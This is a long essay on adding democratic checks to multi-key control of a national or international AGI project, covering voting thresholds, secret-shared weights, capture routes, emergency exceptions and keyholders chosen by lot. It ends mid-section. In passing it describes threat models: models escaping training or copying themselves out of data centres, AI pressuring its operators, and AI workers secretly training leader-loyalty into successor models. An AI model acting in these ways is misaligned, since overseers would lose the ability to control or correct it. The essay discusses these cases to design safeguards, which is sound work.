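# Adding democratic checks to multi-key control of AGI

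## Multi-key control and how keyholders can be captured

Multi-key control is a way to run a project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. A major decision, such as training a much larger model or releasing one, takes effect only if a set number of people or bodies consent. Each person or body whose consent counts is a keyholder, and the number of consents required is the threshold. With a threshold of "6 of 9", six of nine keyholders must agree. Bank vaults that open only with two keys and missile silos where two officers must turn their keys together work on the same principle.

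Multi-key control is meant to stop any single leader from commanding the project alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the firm Gladstone AI, warns that if a national project keeps its secrets and learns to control a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than humans), a handful of people will hold the most powerful technology ever created. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI workers loyal to one leader would remove that restraint. Keyholders restore some of it because they can refuse the leader's commands.

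Keyholders can be captured, meaning that enough of them serve a leader, a faction or themselves instead of the public. How many is enough depends on the threshold.

### Forcing and blocking

When a decision requires the consent of *t* out of *n* keyholders, a captor must control *t* of them to force it through. To block it, the captor must control enough keyholders to leave fewer than *t* free to consent. That takes *n* − *t* + 1 keyholders, the blocking minority. In a 6-of-9 scheme, a captor needs six keyholders to force a decision and four (9 − 6 + 1) to block one.

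| Threshold | Keyholders a captor needs to force a decision | Keyholders a captor needs to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two figures in each row add up to ten, or *n* + 1 in general. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that forcing a decision takes one more keyholder and blocking one takes one fewer. At 9 of 9, a single keyholder who is bribed or stubborn can block every decision. Deadlock can also happen without bribery, since four keyholders who sincerely disagree or can't be reached are enough to stop a 6 of 9 decision.

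With more keyholders, a captor has to control more of them. A threshold of 12 of 18 keeps the two-thirds proportion, but a captor needs twelve keyholders to force an action and seven to block one. A larger group is also slower and less able to keep secrets. Harris and Harris think that security needs will keep the controlling group small, and they accept that checks and balances slow a project down.

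How much harm keyholders do by withholding consent depends on the decision. Refusing to release a model leaves things as they were, but refusing to halt a dangerous training run lets it continue. A designer can therefore require many keyholders to agree to start something, but only a few to stop it.

### Turning the rule into a lock

A voting rule can't by itself stop someone who ignores it. If the project's director has the model running on a nearby server, the director can use it even after nine votes against doing so. A technical lock partly solves this problem. The project encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and divides the means of decrypting them among the keyholders.

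The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to do this in 1979. Suppose the decryption key is the number 5, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, say *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and gives each keyholder one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 5. A single point reveals nothing, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. For a threshold of *t*, the line becomes a polynomial of degree *t* − 1 with the key as its constant term, since it takes exactly *t* points to pin down such a curve. A 6 of 9 lock uses a polynomial of degree five and nine points on it. (Real systems do the sums with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact.)

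Unlocking the weights requires six shares. If four shares are lost and no other copy exists, the weights stay locked permanently, so accidental loss can block access just as a minority of keyholders can by refusing to take part.

The lock opens even if keyholders have been threatened into using their shares. Whoever creates the shares briefly knows the whole key, unless the keyholders generate it jointly. Once six shares have unlocked the weights and the model is running, the people operating the machines have a working copy, and the cryptography can't make them lock it up again. Harris and Harris also note that a nuclear launch crew has roughly two choices, where to aim and whether to fire, while an AI system takes almost any instruction that someone can put into words. In addition to codes and keys, they would therefore want some way to validate the instructions that people give to the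 project's most dangerous models.

### What published plans propose

All the plans that follow exist only on paper. They also differ a good deal in how much they specify.

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. In their chapter on the chain of command, they mostly pose questions for a future designer. How many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision, and which decisions count as major? Who tests the keyholders for signs of duress or foreign influence? How does the leadership stay accountable to elected representatives, as the military is to civilians? How can the project remove people who seem compromised without creating a removal mechanism that can also be compromised?

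Harris and Harris's nearest model is the nuclear chain of command. According to specialists, and contrary to a common belief, base commanders in some contexts hold delegated authority to launch, subject to further checks. Harris and Harris infer that a small group could take narrowly defined decisions in real time and pass the rest up to someone with more democratic accountability. They argue more firmly that overseers should talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers, because leadership teams filter what they pass on. This matters for multi-key control because keyholders who know only what the director tells them will tend to consent to what the director wants.

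In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes an act of Congress empowering a civilian board of technical experts to approve or forbid training models at new scales and using them inside the project. A simple majority would decide lower-risk, reversible matters, such as adopting a new evaluation technique. A supermajority would have to approve decisions that are harder to undo, such as using a newly trained model internally or resuming training after a pause.

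Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't specify the size of the board or the supermajority, but suggests the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for appointments. That agency has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. With all five seats filled, three members of one party could win a simple-majority vote alone. If the supermajority were 4 of 5, they would need one more member, and any two members could block a decision. The party limit therefore stops one party from deciding alone only when a supermajority is required.

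Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to others, partly to avoid concentrating power in the board. But multi-key control would then mostly not cover the decisions a would-be ruler cares about most, such as what to use the system for and against whom.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the most exact voting rule. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it and also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments began to run communications satellites together in the 1960s. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan,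 South Korea and Germany. Voting power would follow ownership, with the US holding 52% and the other eight founders sharing 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, which have agreed not to train frontier models. Later members could buy the remaining 23%, and these could include companies, which would get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, which the US has by itself. Major decisions include the values that developers train into a model, its deployment and the release of its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (6 of 9).

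The double rule gives the members very unequal power. The US can block any major decision alone, because all the other members together have only 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one. To pass one, the US needs the support of five other founders and enough votes to raise its 52% share to two thirds. All eight other founders would bring the total to 67%, just over two thirds, so a smaller group of founders would also need votes from other countries.

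The draft treaty in the plan's appendix includes the vote-share rule but not the founders' rule, and this omission could undo the whole protection. If companies bought the full 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could make every major decision alone. The plan leaves open whether nonvoting shares would count toward the total.

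MacAskill backs the votes with two technical measures to guard against the US seizing the project once AGI exists. First, if technically feasible, each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The newsletter edition of the plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method for this in a footnote. Second, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill doubts that the US would accept the switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

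The coup report advises against a single centralised project unless other risks make one necessary. If a government builds one anyway, the report recommends oversight by several governmental bodies, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations. It also recommends formal rules on how officials may use the AI, and an internal structure in which no individual can decide too much alone, but it does not draft a constitution. For particular actions, it proposes something close to multi-key control. For example, several people would have to give permission before anyone used a model without safeguards, and research that uses more computing power would need approval from more people.

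*AI 2040*, a prominent 2026 plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, divides power between projects rather than among the keyholders of a single project. It recommends that the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly instead of racing in secret, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A critical reply, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the countries could destroy each other's most valuable investments but would have no procedure for settling a dispute first. Whatever its other faults, a keyholder threshold at least provides such a procedure.

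### Four routes to capture

A leader can capture the keyholders by packing, which means filling their seats with loyal people so that every later vote still follows the rules. On a five-member board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model, a president with a friendly Senate could legally appoint three members of the president's party and two sympathetic independents. Packing is slow if the leader has to wait for seats to open one at a time, but creating new seats speeds it up. Under a 6 of 9 threshold, expanding the body to fifteen and appointing six loyalists gives the leader enough votes, just as replacing six incumbents would, unless the threshold rises with the number of seats.

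A leader who cannot appoint keyholders may try to buy or threaten those already in office. Suppose a director offers six of the nine keyholders well-paid posts for life, or lets them know that investigators have started looking into their families. The threshold determines how many keyholders the leader must win over. Under the 6 of 9 rule, a leader who only wants to prevent a shutdown vote needs four. With AI, the pressure may also come from the system that the keyholders are supposed to control, a possibility older institutions never faced. Harris and Harris expect that AI on the path to superintelligence may learn to persuade or compel its operators. They would bar staff from consulting a sufficiently persuasive model alone.

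Keyholders can collude without an outside captor by agreeing among themselves to use the system for their own benefit. For example, they might reserve the strongest model for their own investments or vote to extend their own time in office. Raising the threshold is a weak defence, because the conspirators can offer more keyholders a share of the gains. In a severe case described in the coup report, a committee could stage a coup if developers trained widely deployed, superhuman AI to defer fully to the committee's reading of its rules. The AI systems would obey the committee even if it claimed to be the government, whereas soldiers would ignore a supreme court that did the same.

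In a bypass, the keyholders stay honest but the leader acts without their consent, either by ignoring the rule or by classing a major decision as a minor one. Under MacAskill's plan, a major decision needs the consent of at least six founders and a minor one needs only that of the US, so whoever classifies decisions can remove the need for at least five founders' consent. A leader could also ignore the rule openly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a chief executive whose company had built AGI could outwit the board, collude with it or just stop listening to it.

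The coup report describes a more covert way to bypass the keyholders. A chief executive tells the project's AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. No other human knows, so the keyholders never vote on it. The threshold can't prevent this, so the defence has to come from audits and security.

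### A few rulers instead of one

An obvious objection to multi-key control is that it replaces one ruler with a small council. Nine people who control a superintelligence and answer to nobody are an oligarchy, and requiring six of them to agree gives the other eight billion people no say.

The usual reply is that several keyholders are still harder to capture than one. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in power has a one in five chance of serving a would-be dictator. With nine independent keyholders and a 6 of 9 threshold, the dictator can force a decision only if at least six of them serve the dictator, which happens about three times in a thousand. Blocking a decision takes only four, and the chance that at least four serve the dictator is about 9%. MacAskill argues similarly, without numbers, that few leaders of democracies want a dictatorship, so the median leader in a coalition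 is less likely to want one than a leader picked at random.

The reply is sound, but its figure of three in a thousand assumes that keyholders are captured independently. If one leader chose all nine, or one threat reaches them all, they fail together, and the chance of capture rises back towards one in five. Governments of different countries are probably more independent of each other than nine officials appointed by one president, which is the best argument for MacAskill's version. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

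The same note also counts the people whom the keyholders represent. Moving from one person in charge to a coalition that represents a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This comparison assumes that the coalition's governors act for their populations. If nine governors act for themselves, the gain over a single ruler is a factor of nine. Most of the case for several keys therefore depends on keyholders acting for the public, which having several keys does not ensure. *Should there be just one western AGI project*, an earlier paper by Davidson and Hadshar, lists how effectively a single project could use checks and balances among its open questions.

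### Five democratic checks

Five checks might supply that link. Sortition gives some of the keys to members of the public chosen by lottery, so that no leader picks them. Term limits and rotation replace each keyholder on a known date. Published votes let outsiders see what each keyholder consented to. Under ratification, the keyholders' decisions take effect, or stay in effect, only if the legislature approves them. Recall lets the public or its representatives vote a keyholder out before the term ends.

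The table compares these checks with what each of the four detailed proposals provides for the people who authorise decisions.

| Check | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse | Forethought's Intelsat plan | Forethought's coup report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders drawn by lot | No | No; appointed experts | No; governments send governors | No |
| Term limits and rotation | No | No terms for the board | Only an end date for the whole arrangement | No |
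| Published votes | No; a general call for transparency | No | No | Redacted public information about models and their use, but not votes |
| Legislative ratification | Asks how leaders stay responsible to elected representatives | Congress creates the board and the Senate could confirm members; no approval of single decisions | No | Legislative committees oversee the project; no approval of single decisions |
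| Recall | Asks how to remove compromised people | No | No | No |

None of the five appears in full in any column. The closest matches are legislative checks that act before or around a decision. Congress sets up the board, senators vet its members, and committees ask questions. But a board that senators confirmed in good faith can still approve something the legislature would have refused.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the paper's scope and writes mainly about accidents and loss of control, for which expert judgement matters more than a public mandate. MacAskill prioritizes political feasibility, and gives the US a 52% share because it would probably not join on weaker terms. Harris and Harris want democratic accountability, but they also expect the project to tightly restrict information about major decisions, which is hard to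 reconcile with publishing votes.

The Intelsat plan comes closest to a term limit. Its governing arrangement is interim, and members must replace it no later than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. This clause would make the countries renegotiate their agreement, but it would not require any individual governor to leave. It also lets the original keyholders keep control for up to five years after AGI is developed, which is a long time if superintelligence follows quickly.

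## Sorting decisions by how long they can wait

Before adding democratic checks to multi-key control, a designer should sort the project's decisions by how long they can wait. Legislators could spend months debating a change to the keyholders' voting rules, but they would have no time to debate whether to shut down a model that is copying itself out of a data centre. Three questions are enough to sort most decisions.

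Decisions can be sorted by their decision window, the time before delay does serious harm. If a check takes longer than the window, the action either lapses or goes ahead, depending on the default for when no answer arrives in time.

Keyholders can decide faster and with fewer consents when the project can undo the decision, because they can correct a mistake later. For example, engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a model's weights once someone publishes them.

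Keyholders have a stake in decisions that could give them more power, such as how long they stay in office or whom the model obeys. Someone outside the group has to take part in these decisions, because requiring more keyholders to agree is a weak defence against collusion.

| Decision | Decision window | Can the project undo it? | More power for the deciders? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Minutes to hours | Usually, by restarting | Rarely | The stop stands |
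| Starting a large training run | Weeks to months | Mostly; staff can delete the weights but not what they learned | Some | No run |
| Internal deployment (use by the project's own staff) | Days to weeks | Partly; the model's work remains | Yes, an AI workforce | No deployment |
| Wider permissions for a model | Hours to weeks | Depends; a model with internet access could copy itself | Depends on the access | Permissions stay as they were |
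| Military or police use | Seconds for an act, weeks for a policy | Often not | Yes, directly | No use |
| Changing the model's governing instructions | Weeks | Partly; later models may inherit the change | Yes, if it affects whom the model obeys | Old instructions stay |
| Changing the key rules | Months | Only if the new keyholders agree | Yes, most of all | Old rules stay |

The windows are rough estimates, since nobody has run an AGI project under such rules. Some of these decisions also need to be split into an urgent part and a part that can wait. Shooting down a missile has to happen within seconds, so there is no time for a vote between the warning and the shot. But keyholders can decide weeks earlier whether a model may do that kind of task at all, and on what terms. Governing instructions are the written principles and standing orders that developers train or prompt a model to follow.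 A fault in them may need a fix within hours, but staff can restore the previous version or stop the model, and write new instructions later.

The answers suggest three classes of decision. *Stops* must be made quickly and are usually reversible. *Expansions* are new training runs, internal deployments and wider permissions, which can wait for days or weeks and are only partly reversible. *Power decisions* are military or police use, new governing instructions and new key rules, which can usually wait longest and do most to entrench whoever makes them. An expansion can turn into a power decision, as when a model used for routine research is put in charge of monitoring the keyholders' communications.

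To keep anyone from avoiding checks by misclassifying a decision, the rules should make it easier to move a decision to a stricter class than to a looser one. One keyholder's objection could be enough to move it to a stricter class, while moving it to a looser one would take the full threshold of keyholders. A leader might also widen a model's permissions in many small steps, each too minor for a vote. Auditors should therefore compare the model's current permissions with the last set the keyholders approved, rather than with last week's.

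### Few to stop, many to start

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff, however junior, be able to halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment. They would have to go through only one person, a designated point of contact who carries out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and keep away from the model while on duty, so that it could not manipulate them.

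A written justification would go to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would reach the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision on resuming. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated person, because the data centre would have no outside connection to carry a remote shutdown signal.

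The evidence that this could work comes from other institutions. Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop the line by pulling a cord. CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, began in 1959 and within a year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends adapting CRITIC to carry warnings about dangerous AI capabilities.

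The middle layer is the weak point, because a director who controlled the compliance and risk teams could have them dismiss a threat before the board took it up. Hastings-Woodhouse partly guards against this with separate reports on dangerous capabilities that also go to the board. A stronger safeguard would be to keep the run halted by default until the keyholders had voted.

The proposal makes it harder to continue than to stop. It suggests four checkpoints: before training, after pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), before internal deployment, and before each expansion of the model's access to systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. The project would proceed only if the case was convincing and a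 supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse judged in 2025 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and concluded that pauses would probably be necessary.

The different thresholds follow from how much harm each mistake would do. Let *d* be the harm from a needless halt, *D* the harm from letting a dangerous run continue, and *p* the probability that the run is dangerous. Halting is better on average when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or equivalently when *p* > *d*/(*d* + *D*). If *D* is 999 times *d*, halting breaks even at a one in a thousand chance of danger. The rule for stopping therefore has to respond to weak evidence, such as a single engineer's worry.

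Suppose nine people watch a run, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing a real danger. If any one of them can halt the run, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. If six of them have to notice, the chance is about 2.5%. But if each watcher also has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm in a given week, the one-person rule leads to a needless halt in about 17% of weeks. A project can tolerate that if each halt delays work by an hour or two, but not if it delays work by a month. One person should therefore be able to call a short halt, while a long one should need more people.

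Starting should require more agreement than stopping, because refusing to start causes delay, while a wrongful start may be impossible to undo. Keyholders should need strong evidence of safety before approving a start, and several of them should have to be convinced. This rule also limits what someone can gain by capturing keys, since the power to start can give them a more capable model, while the power to stop lets them delay the project.

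The default for how to count a keyholder's silence should follow the same logic. If a 6 of 9 rule treats silence as refusal, an attacker who cuts off four keyholders can block an expansion. If it treats silence as consent, an attacker who cuts off six can force one through, because their silence counts as the six approvals needed. For expansions and power decisions, silence should count as refusal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently applied a default of this kind to itself. It postponed a training run until January 2027, and *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by then.

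Making a run easy to stop also creates risks. If resuming a halted run takes 6 of 9 keyholders, any four can keep it halted indefinitely, so a rival government could stall the project by bribing four of them. Staff could also disguise sabotage as caution. Hastings-Woodhouse considers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly, but this works only if there is time for a review.

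Stopping is not always safe either. Some models may be defending hospital networks or checking other models for hidden loyalties, and a director might halt a checking model to escape its checks. A better rule would let a few people return the project to the last state the keyholders approved, but not switch off whatever they like.

### How fast things moved in late 2026

The windows for expansions depend on how fast AI is improving. The best public measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not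 be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck over the next year. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

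Because of the acceleration, a period fixed in days covers more and more progress. At twice the earlier pace, a 60-day review spans as much progress as 120 days used to. It would span 78 days' worth at 1.3 times the earlier pace and 180 days' worth at 3 times. A rule that sets a number of days should therefore also specify when the keyholders must reconsider it.

A vote that is due only when someone detects a dangerous capability may come late, because the capability can appear before anyone notices it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports at regular intervals and whenever the project scales up its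 computing by a set amount. Keyholder votes could use the same triggers.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing down enough to steer AI development safely, but rejected a full pause. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

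*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much the waits would delay superintelligence, so its results aren't an independent check on Lifland's.

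| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model (60–90 days in Lifland's estimate) | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

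Gould and Bostock explain that the waits gain so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland similarly notes that other research continues during the pretraining delay, though the modeled effect of that delay is probably slightly too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait so short that it hardly counts as slowing down.

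These figures are disappointing for people who want a slowdown but encouraging for people who want time for a vote. If Lifland is roughly right, keyholders could spend six weeks deciding whether to start a training run, and the project would reach dangerous capabilities only a few days later than it otherwise would. A slow check before internal deployment would delay the project more, because it keeps the new model out of the research that builds its successor. For the same reason, it would do more to hold back a dangerous acceleration. If a design can include only one slow vote on expansions, that vote should probably come before internal deployment.

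*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, assumes a much slower pace. In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, which prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s with models at about the level of top human geniuses. Each increase could then be scheduled, giving keyholders and legislators months to consider it. But a project's design shouldn't depend on having those extra ten years.

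### Whether a race leaves time for checks

Many people doubt that a project with rivals has time for any slow checks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that society may need the option to buy time. They also warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

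Institutions are also under severe pressure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a nimble government would struggle if AI went from about today's level to superintelligence in a year or two.

By Amodei's account, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a project leads its nearest US rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. The same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over a Chinese rival, so three or four in a row could use up most of it. These rough figures assume that the whole project stops during a delay, but Lifland's estimate suggests that the loss from delaying pretraining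 alone is much smaller.

Others reply that the length of these windows is partly a choice. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China. Governments can also impose delays. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. That kept customers from using them, though it doesn't show that research stopped. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, and so favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international deal.

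A decision window can also be too long. Astral Codex Ten warns that a US-China agreement might collapse like earlier arms-control treaties, or that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips might catch up after a decade or more. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training easier to hide, but these limits still leave years for a vote.

Sorting the decisions into classes removes much of the disagreement. No treaty can give people more time to stop an escaping model, but letting one person order a halt is already fast enough. Expansions do face competitive pressure, which governments can reduce by agreement. A single national project would also face less of it than today's companies do, since it would have no domestic rivals at the frontier. A race is a poor reason to rush most power decisions. A rival's progress may be a reason to train a model sooner, but it's hardly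 a reason to let the keyholders quickly extend their own terms. Military use is the hard case, because the rival may be the reason for the decision.

Someone still has to estimate how long each decision can wait, and a director who wants to avoid a check can claim that a competitor is six weeks behind. Karpf (2026) raises a similar worry about industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether AI companies should police themselves when the one calling for a slower pace is winning the race. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate division to track adversaries' progress. If that division reported to the keyholders rather than the director, they could compare the claim with evidence the director hadn't selected.

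### Emergency exceptions

Sometimes an expansion can't wait. Suppose attackers are using AI to break into hospital networks, and the project's model could close the holes if it had access to those networks tonight. An emergency exception lets the project act before the full vote. It is also the easiest way to bypass the keyholders, since a leader who can declare an emergency at will doesn't need to capture any of them. The rules below are suggestions derived from the three questions above, and no AGI project has tested them.

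The person who wants to act should not be the person who declares the emergency. The director could make the request, and a panel of three of the nine keyholders could grant it if all three agree. The timing of the draw matters a great deal. If a leader has captured four keyholders, four of the 84 possible panels consist entirely of captured members, so a random panel has about a 5% chance of being fully captured.

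But if the project draws a new duty panel every week, the leader can wait for a friendly one. The chance that at least one friendly panel comes up within a year is 1 − (80/84)⁵², or about 92%. The project should therefore draw the panel only after receiving the request. A refusal should also bar the director from asking again on the same grounds, since repeated requests would otherwise have the same effect as waiting.

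An exception should expire as soon as the full group could reasonably have met. If the keyholders can all join a secure call within a day, 72 hours leaves a wide margin. By default, the action then lapses and staff withdraw the extra permissions. Extending the exception should require the ordinary threshold, because a panel that could renew its own 72-hour grant could extend it to a month with nine renewals. The director should also immediately send the other six keyholders the request and the reasons, so that any four of them can end the exception early.

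An expiry date protects only against actions the project can undo. A model with broad internet access could copy itself elsewhere in an hour, and withdrawing its permissions three days later wouldn't remove the copy. In the hospital case, the panel should be able to grant access to named networks, with every action logged, but not general internet access.

The exception should never cover changing the key rules, replacing keyholders, extending anyone's term, changing whom the model obeys, or releasing its weights. It should also never allow police or military use against the country's own population, which is what a leader attempting a coup would most want to authorise in a hurry. It shouldn't cover starting a large training run either, since such runs take a long time to prepare and the keyholders can vote during that time.

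A real crisis might still seem to require one of these forbidden decisions. For example, an attack could kill five of the nine keyholders, leaving too few to reach a threshold of six. If the survivors could then rewrite the rules, anyone able to remove five keyholders could bring about a new constitution. Naming substitutes in advance, under the ordinary rules, and having them fill the empty seats automatically is safer. Until the substitutes take their seats, the survivors can only halt actions.

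## Choosing some keyholders by lot

A citizen keyholder is a member of the public chosen by lot to hold a key, alone or as part of a jury. None of the four detailed plans for an AGI project includes one, so a designer has to work from other examples, mainly citizens' assemblies, ancient Athens and the volunteers who help guard the internet's most important signing key.

### From the invitation to the key

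In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people study a public question and recommend what to do. Organisers usually post invitations to a large number of random people and then choose the members from those who volunteer, as *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes. For an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, obtained 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. The US and the UK have no population register, so organisers there need another source, such as a list of postal addresses.

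People who volunteer differ from those who ignore the letter, and the second stage corrects for this. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers set quotas for traits such as age, education and political opinion. A panel of 100 for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 30 to 36 people with a college degree. An algorithm then picks at random among the panels that meet every quota.

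For an AGI project, the quota on political opinion matters most. Suppose 35% of the public backs a leader, and these supporters are twice as likely as other people to volunteer. They would then make up 70 of every 135 volunteers, or 52%. A quota would bring their share of the keyholders chosen by lot back to 35%, if volunteers are honest about their views.

Security vetting can distort the pool just as badly. If the director's staff find excuses to reject half of the leader's opponents, supporters again make up 52% of those who remain. Athens partly addressed this problem by allowing appeals. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, written in the fourth century BC, every official was examined before taking office. The Council once had the final say on whether to reject its own incoming members and the nine chief magistrates, but later anyone it rejected could appeal to a court.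 An AGI project could likewise allow appeals, and it could also publish the grounds for rejection and use vetters who don't report to the director. It should vet the whole pool before the final draw, so that auditors can compare the pool's political make-up before and after vetting.

Citizen keyholders would then need training. Members of a 2026 assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, worked for about 40 hours over three weekends, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Keyholders with a similar amount of time would need to spend some of it practicing. They could read an old safety case, question the engineers who wrote it, and rehearse saying no to a director who insists the matter is urgent.

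Some of the people drawn will drop out. Assos and colleagues studied data from 25 American and Canadian assemblies and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Organisers have to name alternates in advance because it is too late to recruit anyone by the first day. Assos and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates each member's chance of dropping out and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assemblies, the algorithm kept panels more representative than the usual rules of thumb did, and it needed fewer alternates.

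The algorithm assumes that members drop out independently, which is reasonable for strangers who fall ill or lose their childcare. Intimidation would break this assumption, because the jurors who oppose a leader might all withdraw in the same week. A project would therefore need many more alternates than an ordinary assembly does, all already vetted and trained.

Finally, the project should keep the citizens' names secret while they serve. But secrecy makes the draw harder to check, so a leader could fill the jury with loyalists. One solution is to give every vetted volunteer a number, publish the list of numbers and draw from it in public. Volunteers can check that their numbers are on the list, and a court can confirm that each number belongs to a real person who met the quotas.

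### Three citizens or one jury

A project could give three citizens a key each and require two of them to consent. Or it could give a single key to a jury of 25, which could use it only if 17 jurors agreed. Both rules require about two thirds to agree, but they differ greatly in how well they protect against a leader with a loyal minority.

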